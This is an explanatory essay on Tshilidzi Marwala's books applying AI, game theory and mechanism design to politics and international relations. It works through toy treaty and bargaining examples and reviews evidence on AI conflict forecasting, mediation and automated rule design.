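# Tshilidzi Marwala's books on AI, game theory and mechanism design in politics and international relations

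## What are the books, and what theory do they rest on?

Tshilidzi Marwala is a South African engineer and AI researcher. He has been Rector of the United Nations University, the UN's academic body in Tokyo, since March 2023, and previously ran the University of Johannesburg. In two of his more than 30 books, he argues that AI, combined with a branch of economics called mechanism design, can improve how countries deal with one another.

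Palgrave Macmillan published the first book, Marwala's *Artificial Intelligence, Game Theory and Mechanism Design in Politics* (hereafter "the politics book"), in August 2023. It has 212 pages and 13 chapters. After the introduction come chapters on game theory, mechanism design and AI, and most of the others each cover one technology, such as deep learning, robotics or blockchain. It is written for scholars of international relations, politics, sustainable development and AI.

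The second book, on international relations, is Marwala's *Mechanism Design, Behavioral Science and Artificial Intelligence in International Relations*, published on 22 July 2024 by Morgan Kaufmann, an imprint of Elsevier. Elsevier names computer scientists and AI researchers as the main audience, but also includes policymakers. Elsevier's web page for the book lists 15 chapters, apparently from an earlier plan, and none of their titles mentions behavioral science. The published book has 21 chapters in three sections. Chapter 2 covers interstate conflict, which the earlier list placed after three chapters of theory, and treaties, economics and climate change each get a later chapter. The book is thus organized mostly by problem, whereas the politics book is organized mostly by technology.

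### The shared thesis

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An analyst writes down the players, the rules and what each player stands to gain, then works out what the players will end up doing. Mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a desired outcome. In their textbook chapter *Mechanism design*, Osborne and Rubinstein describe this as reversing the usual method.

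Marwala wants to do this for world politics. The summary of the politics book lists peace, more trade, democracy and economic development as outcomes that well-chosen rules might bring about. In the abstract of the later book's first chapter, Marwala proposes combining mechanism design with AI "to optimize strategic interactions between nations". Both statements take the goal as given. That is reasonable for peace, which most governments at least say they want, but much less reasonable for democracy, which some players would see as a threat.

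The idea predates both books. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theories*, Marwala and Hurwitz (2017) examined a dozen economic theories and asked what happens to each when machines take over decisions from people. They called mechanism design "in essence reverse game theory" and compared it to an autopilot, which picks the speed, angle and altitude that give passengers the smoothest flight through turbulence. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out the hard part, which is that governments, unlike turbulence, have interests, and they study the rules and change their behaviour to get a better deal.

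The paper is more specific about what AI contributes to game theory than to mechanism design. For games too complicated to solve by hand, Marwala and Hurwitz propose building many software players, letting them interact, and observing the equilibrium. On mechanism design, they say little more than that deep learning and big data open "exciting avenues". Marwala has since filled this gap in *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, an August 2026 article published by the United Nations University. He describes AI systems that explore millions of possible sets of rules and simulate how players would respond to each. This is automated mechanism design, the use of computation to search for good rules.

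### Two states and a choice to arm

An invented example, not one of Marwala's, illustrates the theory. Two rival states must each choose between arming and restraint. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The layout is standard in the study of world politics. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, for example, also starts from two actors who can each cooperate or defect. Arming brings A 4 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 2 instead of 1 if B arms, so A does better by arming whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both arm and end up with 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained.

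Mutual arming is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Marwala and Hurwitz define the term more loosely, as a position that no player can improve by playing further, so a reader of their definition could miss that both states would gain if they changed course together.

If the rules change so that any state that arms is certain to lose 1.5, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Arming brings 2.5 against a restrained rival, where restraint brings 3, and 0.5 against an armed one, where restraint brings 1. Both states therefore restrain themselves, and neither incurs the penalty. Any certain penalty above 1 has this effect, but if inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 2.

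Nobody can force the two states to sign such a treaty, so its rules must satisfy a participation constraint, the requirement that each player be at least as well off taking part as staying out. If the treaty takes effect only once both have signed, a state that stays out sends both back to the arms race and gets 2 instead of 3, so both have reason to sign. If the treaty binds any state that signs, even alone, the signatory restrains itself for fear of the penalty while the outsider arms freely and gets 4. Each state then does better by staying out, whatever the other does, so the decision to sign poses the same dilemma as the original decision to arm.

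The penalty also works only if somebody knows who has armed. If the inspectors rely on each state's own declaration, a state can arm, declare restraint and keep its payoff of 4. Rules are incentive compatible when each player does best by reporting truthfully, and a treaty that rests on self-declaration does not meet that condition.

### What honesty costs

Truthful reporting is harder to secure when no inspector could find the hidden fact, such as how badly a government wants a deal. Roger Myerson, an economist who shared the 2007 Nobel prize for mechanism design, works through a small example in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007). One seller and one buyer bargain over a single object, which is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely.

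A mediator might ask the buyer and seller for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, set the price halfway between the two. This rule rewards lying. A seller who truthfully reports a value of $0 has an equal chance of selling at $10 or $50, for an expected profit of $30. If the same seller claims a value of $80, there is an equal chance of no sale or a sale at $90, for an expected profit of $45.

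Myerson's remedy is to make bluffing risky. Two eager parties always trade, at $50. When only one party is eager, the mediator lets the sale go ahead with probability q, and the eager party earns a margin of y dollars. The reluctant party will not trade at a loss, so y can be at most 20 (the participation constraint). For the eager party to prefer honesty, q can be at most 25/(50 − y). The mediator does best by setting y at 20 and q at 5/6. An eager seller then expects $33.33 whether honest or lying, and so has no reason to lie.

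Ensuring that honesty means that one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both sides does not happen. The same logic applies to governments in negotiations, where the one that most needs an agreement has good reason to hide that need. How tightly such results limit treaties is a question for later.

The revelation principle makes the designer's task more manageable. It holds that any result rational players would reach under some institution can also be reached by an incentive-compatible plan. To prove it, suppose players would have lied under the original rules. A mediator can collect their true information, work out the lies they would have told, and carry out what the original rules would have done in response. Nobody then gains by lying to the mediator. A person or program looking for good rules can therefore search only among rules that reward honesty.

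### Who would punish a state?

All of this depends on the mediator. Myerson assumes a trustworthy one who takes confidential reports and follows the plan. The arming example needs a stronger mediator, able to take 1.5 from an unwilling state. Leonid Hurwicz, who introduced the concept of incentive compatibility in 1972 and shared Myerson's prize, devoted his own lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), to enforcement. The lecture contrasts Plato, who thought it absurd that a city's rulers should need oversight, with the Roman poet Juvenal, who pointed out that guards cannot be trusted either.

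Juvenal's worry about who will guard the guards normally applies between states. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Other countries can punish a violator on their own, but if cutting off trade hurts them too, each has a motive to leave the job to somebody else. Enforcement is therefore another game with its own equilibrium, and it needs its own rules.

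The rivals can sometimes punish violations themselves. If they face the same choice every year, each can hold back for as long as the other does and arm permanently after a violation. A state that cheats then gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year, so restraint holds if each state values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. The threat works only if violations are detected. AI might help by sorting through evidence of who is arming, but it does not create an authority that both states would obey. Without some source of punishment, no set of rules stops both states from arming and getting 2 each.

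### What behavioral science adds

Marwala and Hurwitz noted in 2017 that mechanism design assumes rational players. The international relations book questions this assumption. The abstract of its closing chapter, *Conclusions and lessons from mechanism design, behavioral science, and artificial intelligence*, begins with the traditional view of states as rational and self-interested, and describes understanding human behaviour as one of the means to a more peaceful world. According to the abstract of the chapter *Interstate conflict*, behavioral science helps explain how people reach decisions, their biases and group dynamics.

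The underlying idea is that leaders have limited information and limited time to digest it. The 2017 paper took this from Herbert Simon, who called it bounded rationality and held that people in that position settle for a choice that is good enough. It also drew on Daniel Kahneman's work on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

Both matter for the arming treaty. A penalty of 1.5 deters a leader who believes it is certain, because the gain from arming is only 1. A leader who believes, rightly or wrongly, that inspectors miss half of all violations expects to lose only 0.75, and arms. But if that leader also feels losses twice as keenly as gains, the 0.75 weighs as much as 1.5, and the treaty holds. A designer who knows only that leaders are biased cannot tell which way the rules will fail. The designer also needs to know which biases they have, how strong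 those biases are, and whether they persist when cabinets and ministries turn one person's view into a state's decision.

Marwala's publisher describes the plan as using AI to predict how the various actors will behave and then designing mechanisms that take this behaviour into account. This is a coherent answer to the rationality problem, but it relies less on economic theory and more on prediction, so the rules can be no better than the forecasts behind them. The emphasis has also changed since 2017, when Marwala and Hurwitz mostly expected AI to reduce human failings by filling in missing information and making decisions more consistent. In the later book, those failings are something for a designer to study and work around. The closing chapter's abstract calls the application of all three fields to international relations "still in its infancy".

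### Reception

Gulustan Dogan reviewed Marwala's politics book in *Computing Reviews* on 29 December 2023. Booksellers quote Dogan calling it "an enjoyable read" for people interested in its mix of fields, but that line doesn't assess the book's argument. The University of Johannesburg's research database listed 20 citations for *Artificial Intelligence, Game Theory and Mechanism Design in Politics* in the academic index Scopus in early May 2026. Marwala's international relations book had 3 in late November 2026, more than two years after publication. Both counts are small, and a citation can be a passing mention.

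A companion volume, *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* (Ndzendze and Marwala, 2023), has received more searching criticism. Bhaso Ndzendze and Marwala review realism, liberalism, dependency theory and several other established theories of world politics to see whether they can account for AI, and conclude that the theories are adequate if scholars adapt them. The book had 19 Scopus citations in April 2026.

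Amelia Arsenault's *Review* (2023), for the website E-International Relations, praised the book's ambition and its refusal to treat AI as a humanlike agent. Arsenault, a doctoral student at Cornell University, also welcomed the advice to draw on several theories at once, and the reminder that the systems then in use were "narrow", each built for a specific task. (That last point has dated. Marwala's own article of 2026 describes AI agents that negotiate, compete and cooperate with one another.)

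Arsenault's main complaint was lack of depth. Ndzendze and Marwala propose a formula for the "AI balance of power" that combines a state's innovation scores, AI patents and technology exports and compares them with a rival's. Arsenault objected that patents differ enormously in what they make possible, and that software is much harder to count than tanks. She also faulted Ndzendze and Marwala for reporting a negative correlation between democracy and AI without explaining how one would harm the other. Maksim Nikulin, in his *Book Review* (2024) for a Russian journal of international relations, found the coverage of the theories uneven and thought the book somewhat overrated AI's influence on world affairs.

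The objection to the formula also applies to mechanism design, though neither reviewer was writing about that. Anyone who wants to set a penalty that outweighs the gain from arming must first estimate that gain, and counting patents will not measure it when the weapon is software.

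## Can AI help diplomats foresee conflict and negotiate?

According to the abstract of *Interstate conflict*, a chapter of Marwala's international relations book, AI can analyse large amounts of data to predict where conflict is likely and recommend ways to resolve it. Mechanism design provides a framework for a settlement, and behavioural science helps explain leaders' choices.

Marwala returned to the subject in *The Algorithmic Architecture of Peace*, a United Nations University article of April 2026. He lists power imbalances, proximity, economic interdependence and the strength of democratic institutions among the drivers of conflict, and argues that algorithms increasingly manage what governments used to manage through policy. He therefore wants "micro" governance of how developers build each algorithm and "macro" governance of the combined effects of algorithms on markets, institutions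 and the balance of power. He also asks for accountable algorithms, economic systems that promote stability as well as efficiency, and continuous oversight through bodies such as the UN.

Most of this concerns how to stop AI from causing conflict, rather than how to use AI to prevent it. On prevention, Marwala says that well-governed AI can improve early warning in Africa, but he cites no system or result. The evidence is in his own earlier experiments, which used much the same list of drivers as inputs. He still relied on that work in *AI and International Relations*, a United Nations University article of November 2023, where he cited a 2011 book on modelling militarized conflict as a framework for achieving peace.

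### What an alarm was worth in 2007

In *Artificial Intelligence for Conflict Management*, Habtemariam, Marwala and Lagazio (2007) tried to predict when a militarized dispute would begin between two states. Militarized disputes include explicit threats of force as well as fighting. They used records from 1946 to 1992, each covering one pair of states in one year, and kept only pairs of neighbours and pairs that included a major power. Of the 27,737 records, 892 marked the start of a dispute.

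The programs used seven facts about each pair of states: whether they were allies, whether they shared a border, how far apart their capitals were, whether either was a major power, how much stronger one was than the other, how democratic the less democratic one was, and how much they traded relative to the size of their economies.

The researchers trained a neural network and a support vector machine on 500 peaceful records and 500 dispute records, chosen at random. A neural network adjusts the connections between layers of simple units until its outputs match the known answers. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin. The researchers then tested both on the remaining 26,737 records, which included 392 disputes.

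| | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes caught, out of 392 | 295 | 297 |
| False alarms | 5,431 | 6,881 |
| Share of alarms that were real | 5.2% | 4.1% |

The support vector machine classified 79% of the records correctly. A program that always predicted peace would have scored 98.5% but caught no disputes, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here. A better measure is the share of alarms that were real, which was 5.2%, or one real alarm for every 18 false ones. That is still more than three times the rate of disputes among all the records, which was about 1.5%.

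These figures slightly understate the program's performance. The training set used up more than half of all the disputes but less than 2% of the peaceful records, which left disputes rarer in the test set than in the full set of records. If the program had caught the same share of disputes and raised false alarms at the same rate on the full set, about 11% of its alarms would have been real. A foreign ministry that responded to every alarm would have acted nine times for each real dispute. That might be worthwhile if the ministry only made a phone call each time, but not if it imposed sanctions.

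A more serious problem is that the experiment did not test forecasting. The researchers split the records at random, so the programs could learn from disputes in the 1980s and then "predict" disputes in the 1950s. Borders and distances hardly ever change, and alliances change slowly, so a pair of rivals that clashed repeatedly could appear in both the training set and the test set with almost the same facts. Forecasters have only past records, so a fair test trains the program on the years before some date and tests it on later ones.

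### From prediction to "control"

Marwala and Lagazio had already tried to go beyond prediction. *Modeling and Controlling Interstate Conflict* (2007), first presented at a conference in 2004, borrows the feedback loop that engineers use to keep a machine in a desired state. A neural network uses the same seven facts to predict peace or conflict. When it predicts conflict, a search program changes one or more of four of those facts (democracy, alliances, relative power and trade) until the network predicts peace.

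Marwala and Lagazio ran the search on 286 disputes that the network had correctly identified. Changing democracy alone produced a prediction of peace in 90% of them, and changing alliances alone did so in 77%. Changing either trade or relative power alone did so in all of them. They described these as conflicts that "could have been avoided" and recommended that policymakers increase all four. The claim reappears in *Rational Choice and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), with slightly lower figures of 98% for trade and 99% for relative power.

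The search found a set of inputs that made this particular network predict peace. Changing those inputs in the real world would bring peace only if they were causes of it, and a variable can predict peace without causing it. For example, states that trust each other tend to form alliances, so an alliance may be a sign of good relations that would exist without it. Companies may also trade less with a country when they expect trouble there. A longer account, *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes* (Marwala, Lagazio and Tettey, 2007), uses each variable's value from the year before, so the dispute itself could not have reduced the trade figure, but fear of a dispute still could have. To learn whether trade prevents disputes, a researcher needs cases where trade changed for an unrelated reason, such as the opening of a new shipping route.

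The 2007 experiment gives another reason for doubt. The neural network and the support vector machine were about equally good at catching disputes, but their results implied incompatible ways to prevent them when Habtemariam and his co-authors changed one variable at a time. With trade set to its maximum for every pair of countries, the support vector machine no longer predicted any of the disputes it had caught, but the neural network still predicted 94% of its own. Setting democracy to its maximum eliminated all the network's predictions of conflict. For the support vector machine, setting democracy to its minimum also reduced the number of disputes caught, from 295 to 205, which would imply that autocracy reduces conflict too. Habtemariam and his colleagues acknowledged that these results were inconsistent.

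The advice on relative power is the hardest to defend. Relative power is the ratio of the stronger state's power to the weaker state's, and Marwala and Lagazio suggested increasing it through military spending. That works only if the stronger state arms and the weaker one does not respond. If both arm, the ratio may not change, and they end up in the arms race that a treaty is supposed to prevent. The longer account also mentions military intervention as a way to promote democracy, although using force against another state is itself a militarized dispute.

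Marwala and colleagues were more cautious in that account. They warned that the network's many false alarms would waste resources, that relative power changes only over decades, and that a government should not apply the model "blindly". They wanted human experts to choose among the options the system suggested. Experts can judge which options are affordable, but the model doesn't help them judge which would work.

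### How good are forecasts now?

Conflict researchers now test forecasts against events that have not yet happened, which the 2007 experiment did not do. The best-known test is a contest organized by VIEWS, a Scandinavian early-warning project. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes how 13 teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast deaths in armed conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025.

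In an earlier VIEWS contest, most models did worse on common measures than a forecast that nothing would change, and even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. The new contest therefore encouraged teams to submit a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities. No deaths occur in 87% of country-months, so the best single guess for a tense but peaceful country is usually zero. An average can also mislead, because a 1% chance of 120 deaths averages out at a harmless-looking 1.2, which hides the small chance of disaster that a diplomat most needs to know about.

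Partway through the forecasting period, in February 2025, PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reported that a simple benchmark supplied by the organizers was ahead of every team's model, both for countries and for smaller areas. Recent violence is a good guide to where violence will continue, and it is hard to improve on. It can also mislead. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents a rival model, gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS system predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, and the rival model predicted that many in 8. There were 7 such squares in reality. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. (This is a single example, chosen by the rival's developers.)

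Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a mixed record. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two of them whether conflict deaths in each of 22 countries would rise at least 30% above their recent level over the next 30 days. Nemkova compared them with a simple statistical model that used eleven figures about recent violence, without the country's name. Nemkova trained this model on the first 60% of each country's months and tested all the systems on the same later months.

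The statistical model's published scores imply that it correctly predicted 78 of 132 escalations and raised 178 false alarms. About 30% of its alarms were real, while escalations occurred in 20% of all cases. Both language models did worse overall. In the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage relative to the amount of violence, Llama 3.3 predicted escalation every time. In the four with the most, GPT-4o never predicted it. Giving the language models recent counts of violent events lowered their overall scores further. But both language models are old, and in the main test they received only a country's name and a date.

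Newer systems are much better at forecasting in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares AI with people who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. ForecastBench asks only about events that have not yet happened, so a language model cannot recall the outcomes from its training data. Such recall is a new form of the random-split problem, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) treats it as a persistent flaw in tests of geopolitical forecasting.

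The research group Epoch AI explains that some ForecastBench questions come from a database of political violence, while others come from economic databases and prediction markets. An overall score equal to that of the best human forecasters therefore does not measure how well AI foresees wars. The evidence for Marwala's claim that AI can identify likely conflicts is strongest where people are already fighting. It is much weaker for new conflicts between states, which are the subject of his chapter.

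### Can AI help two sides agree?

Experiments on mediation are newer and smaller. For *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) recruited 164 people in the United States to play an online seller whose customer claims to have received the wrong basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the customer. The two sides argued over a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had posted about each other, and either could walk away.

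Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator who was recruited online and not required to have professional training, and some had no mediator. In the AI version, a small model read each message and rated the need to step in from one to ten. When the rating exceeded seven, a larger model wrote to both sides.

Talks failed in 47.3% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human one. With only 50 to 59 disputes in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, so the study does not show that AI mediation leads to more agreements.

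It did find that the AI had a calming effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI stepped in, but did not change significantly after a human did. A language model rated the emotions, and its ratings for anger agreed only moderately with people's. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human novices. In one case, it proposed that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, and that both sides post neutral updates to their reviews. When the two sides cared about different things, sellers tended to get a better result with the AI than with a human mediator. The evidence that both sides gained together was just short of statistical significance.

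The mediators in the experiment could see how much each side said it cared about each issue. This is the most important detail for diplomacy, because an AI that knows what both sides want can suggest good trades, but a government may not reveal what it wants. The experiment therefore avoided the problem in Myerson's bargaining example, where each side has reason to misstate how much it cares.

An AI might be able to work out what negotiators want. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that talks to people before mediation to prepare them for it. The system inferred their preferences with a typical error of 0.61, against 0.95 for human mediators, and raised their trust and confidence about as much as human mediators did. However, the study used only one scenario, and its participants had little to lose by being frank. A foreign ministry would choose its words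 more strategically if it knew a machine was estimating how far it would give way.

Some companies, including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, already use AI agents to negotiate deals with suppliers (MIT Sloan, 2026). *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a large competition between AI negotiators in which warmer negotiators were more likely to reach a deal and longer conversations were more likely to end without one. But unlike a company whose supplier breaks a contract, a government whose enemy breaks a ceasefire usually cannot go to court.

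### Preparation and authority

Diplomats have so far used AI mainly for preparation. The Belfer Center's report *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (December 2025) lists uses such as drafting speeches, analysing videos of Security Council debates, sorting emails to consulates and simulating negotiations. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) describes a tool that compares two sides' negotiating positions to find areas of agreement that might lead to a ceasefire. Speed could be valuable here because the chance to negotiate is often brief.

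Climate talks can have more than 120 agenda items and 100,000 pages of documents, which is a particular burden for small delegations. In a trial in Bonn in July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries used AI to organize their priorities and look for shared positions. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* reports that 91% said they had found insights they would otherwise have missed, and that coordination took 60% less time. This evidence is weak because the founders of the company that supplied the AI wrote the article, and the figures come from feedback after the sessions. The trial also did not test whether AI helps opponents to agree, because the negotiators were preparing together.

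Careful tests of AI in foreign policy are rare. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 research records and found 12 papers that evaluated AI for this purpose. Seven of those used substitutes for real diplomacy, such as the board game Diplomacy. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and governments may be running tests in secret. Such tests are hard to run because states hide their aims and disagree about what counts as success, and nobody can observe how a negotiation would have gone without the AI.

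Pozniak and Sania recommend dividing diplomatic work into limited tasks that somebody can check, such as mapping each side's interests, listing policy options, reviewing draft wording and tracking compliance. After each task, a human who is accountable for the decision takes over. Marwala's idea of AI that recommends ways to resolve a conflict fits this approach if "recommend" means adding options to a list. An official can check a summary against the documents and easily reject a bad option. A concession made in talks is much harder to undo, because the other side has learned how far the government is willing to go.

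Human approval does not guarantee a good decision, though, because an official who can overrule the machine still has to recognize when it is wrong. fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?* cites a 2024 review of many experiments, which found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The teams were good at creating content but poor at making decisions.

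## Can AI design better treaties and institutions?

Forecasting and mediation help states work within existing rules, but Marwala also wants AI to improve the rules. The abstract of his international relations book calls AI and mechanism design "a vital tool for solving collective action problems". In such problems, everyone would gain if all contributed, but each gains more by letting others contribute. He expects AI to find better rules for cooperation on climate change, trade and security.

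The chapter abstracts are more general. The *International treaties* abstract covers AI's effect on writing and enforcing treaties, particularly those on data and AI ethics. According to the *Economics* abstract, AI will make markets more efficient. The abstract of Marwala's climate chapter lists smart utilities, precision agriculture and research into how people save energy. All of these could cut emissions, but a country can adopt them on its own. The difficulty with climate treaties is getting countries to do more than is in their individual interest.

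### How a computer searches for rules

Computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm set out automated mechanism design in 2002. The method has five steps, which the earlier arming treaty can illustrate:

1. State the goal as a number, such as the two rivals' combined payoff.
2. Model the players, including what each can do, knows and wants.
3. Propose a rule, such as a penalty of 0.5 for arming.
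4. Simulate how the players respond. With a penalty of 0.5, both still arm.
5. Score the result, change the rule, try again and keep the best one.

The program would soon find a penalty above 1 that works. This case can be solved by hand, but a treaty among many states, covering several issues over decades, is too complicated for that. Marwala writes in an August 2026 article for United Nations University that the method already benefits digital advertising, logistics and "conflict management", though he gives no example of its use in conflict management.

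The result is only as good as the model of the players, and some combinations of requirements are impossible for any rule to meet.

### Three states and a shared project

Another invented example, again not Marwala's, shows why. Three states are considering a shared project and would split the cost equally. After paying its share, State A would gain 20, State B would gain 10 and State C would lose 25. The net gain is 5, so the project is worth doing, but each state knows only its own figure. If the decision depended on the sum of their reports, C would exaggerate its loss to stop the project and A would exaggerate its gain to save it.

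The Clarke pivot rule, which economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, removes the temptation. A state whose report changes the decision pays an amount equal to the loss that the change causes the other states.

| | Net value of project | Total for the other two | Payment | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State A** | +20 | −15 | 15 | +5 |
| **State B** | +10 | −5 | 5 | +5 |
| **State C** | −25 | +30 | 0 | −25 |

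Without A, the project would leave the other two worse off by 15 in total and would not go ahead, so A pays 15. B pays 5 for the same reason. C pays nothing because the project goes ahead with or without its report. If C blocks the project by claiming a loss of 31, it deprives the others of 30 and must pay 30 to avoid a loss of 25, so lying leaves it worse off.

But if everyone reports honestly, C ends up 25 worse off and would not join, which breaks the participation constraint. The 20 that A and B pay would not cover C's loss, and promising it to C would give C a reason to lie. If C reported a loss of 29, the project would still go ahead, but A would pay 19 and B would pay 9. C would collect 28 and, after its real loss of 25, gain 3. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains that sharing out the surplus destroys the incentive to be honest, while wasting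 it is inefficient.

Blocs are another problem. If A and B secretly agree to report +30 each, the project would go ahead even if either one withdrew support, so neither pays.

Economists have found ways to relax some of these requirements, but each has a drawback. A rule from 1979 balances the budget by making honesty each player's best choice on average, rather than in every case. Some players would still prefer to stay out, so the rule works only where taking part is compulsory.

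In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an object. If it is uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile, no rule can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens while also making honesty in both sides' interest, keeping participation voluntary and needing no outside money. In Myerson's earlier bargaining example, a small case of the same problem, a good sale was lost one time in twelve.

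The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a 1990 result showing that, if all players must agree to a shared project, the chance of funding it falls towards zero as the number of players grows. The Academy suggests this may help explain why English villages drained their marshes long before French villages, where drainage required unanimous consent. A climate treaty needs the consent of far more parties than a village project does, and those parties have more to hide.

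This means that some worthwhile treaties will fail, though others are still possible. At best, AI can find the rules under which the fewest worthwhile treaties fail.

### Treaties without an enforcer

Governments may break their promises even when they have nothing to hide. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett examined which treaties could last despite this. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

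Suppose there are ten identical states. Cutting emissions costs a state 4 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1.5, so no state will cut alone. Treaty members decide together, and three are enough to make cutting worthwhile, because each then gets 4.5 at a cost of 4. If one leaves, the other two stop cutting and all three are worse off, so none leaves. An outsider already gets 4.5 without cutting and would net only 2 if it joined, so no other state signs, even though each would gain 11 if all ten cut emissions.

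Raising the benefit of each cut reduces the number of states that sign. At 2.5 per cut, two members are enough, so only two sign, although full cooperation would be worth 21 to each state. At 0.45, nine sign, but full cooperation would be worth only 0.5 to each. Barrett concluded that treaties of this kind attract many members only when there is little to gain from them. A faster computer would find the same equilibrium, because changing it requires changing the payoffs.

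### Ways around the limits

Side payments are the most obvious way. In the shared project, A and B gain 30 between them, so they could pay C 26 and all three would benefit. But C would again benefit from claiming a loss of 29. One answer is to base payments on something outsiders can measure. Under the "Themis" scheme in Rasmussen (2026), *Climate Incentives*, countries that emit more per person than the world average of 6.6 tonnes pay those that emit less. This gives countries little to lie about, but the calculations assume that every country joins, and the biggest emitters would have to volunteer to pay.

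If a treaty is linked to trade, states that stay out lose trade. *Climate agreements need to look more like trade treaties* cites the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade in the chemicals it covers. In the ten-state example, once a treaty is in force, any loss of trade above 2.5 makes joining the better choice. But members must also be willing to give up that trade, or outsiders will not believe the threat.

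States can also make their promises conditional. Oechssler, Pröschel and colleagues (2023) blame free-riding under the Paris Agreement on pledges that mostly do not depend on what others do. They propose an alternative modelled on a compact among US states to change how they choose presidential electors, which takes effect only once enough states have joined. A game in Rasmussen's *Climate Change Cooperation* (2026) shows the advantage of committing together. A hundred players have one euro each, and whatever they put into a pot is doubled and shared equally. A player who alone contributes a euro gets back two cents, but if all commit to contributing theirs, each gets back two euros.

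Repeated dealings also help, as in the arming example, but less so with climate change, because a country that retaliates by polluting more also harms itself.

AI has most to offer in finding approximate solutions. *Solving the Global Warming Problem* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2012) begins with a market in which every country has the same duty to cut pollution and can pay others to do its share. This produces the right amount of effort, but countries that find cuts expensive may refuse to join. The paper's formula implies that if the least efficient country is half as efficient as the average, the market fails once each country keeps more than a third of the benefit of its own effort. Countries would then make substantial cuts for their own sake even without the market, and the least efficient one would rather benefit from those cuts without joining.

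Martimort and Sand-Zantman propose a choice of two contracts instead. A country can carry on as usual and pay a fixed sum into a green fund, or make a different payment and receive a subsidy for every cut. The subsidy is below the ideal level to keep payments low enough for every country to join. Each country's choice roughly reveals how costly its cuts are. A computer could search for better sets of contracts using more realistic models of countries, but the enforcement problem would remain. Martimort and Sand-Zantman warn in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate-Change Agreements* that weak enforcement makes "business as usual" more likely.

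*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that AI could supply some of the missing enforcement. States would deploy AI agents that comply with the treaties their governments have signed. This would restrain only what governments do through those agents, and rivals would still have to check that no government had replaced its agents.

### From taxes to a common pool

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), the best-known experiment in automated rule-making, simulated an economy in which four software workers of differing skill gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for coins. Each worker learned by trial and error to earn money without working too hard. A planner program set tax rates for seven income brackets ten times per game and divided the revenue equally among the workers. It could observe their incomes but not their skills. Its goal was to maximize equality multiplied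 by total income, so an economy that was rich but very unequal, or equal but poor, scored low.

The planner scored 16% higher than the next best system, a tax formula based on the work of economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no taxes, equality was 47% higher and output 11% lower. The workers learned to reduce their tax by alternating between high and low incomes, but the planner's taxes still worked well.

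Zheng and colleagues then tried one learned tax schedule on people who played online for real money. They removed trading, because they could not make it easy enough to use, and cut the income thresholds to a third. The schedule beat having no taxes on the planner's objective but only roughly matched the Saez formula, so the 16% advantage disappeared. It beat every alternative on another measure that gives more weight to poorer players. People also behaved differently from the software, for example by blocking one another's access to resources.

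Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, dealt with that problem by modelling real people first. In their game, a manager hands out resources from a common pool, and four players each decide how much to return. Players keep what they don't return as earnings, and returned resources grow by 40%, up to the pool's limit. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, used these imitations to train an AI manager, and tested the manager with new people.

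Players earned about 150% more under the AI manager than under the best of three fixed rules, and the earnings were divided more evenly. The best fixed rule gave players resources in proportion to what they had last returned. Anyone who returned nothing was therefore permanently excluded, and no game under that rule finished with all four players active. Equal shares encouraged free-riding, and the pool usually ran out. When players kept everything, the AI typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then tempted them back with a generous offer.

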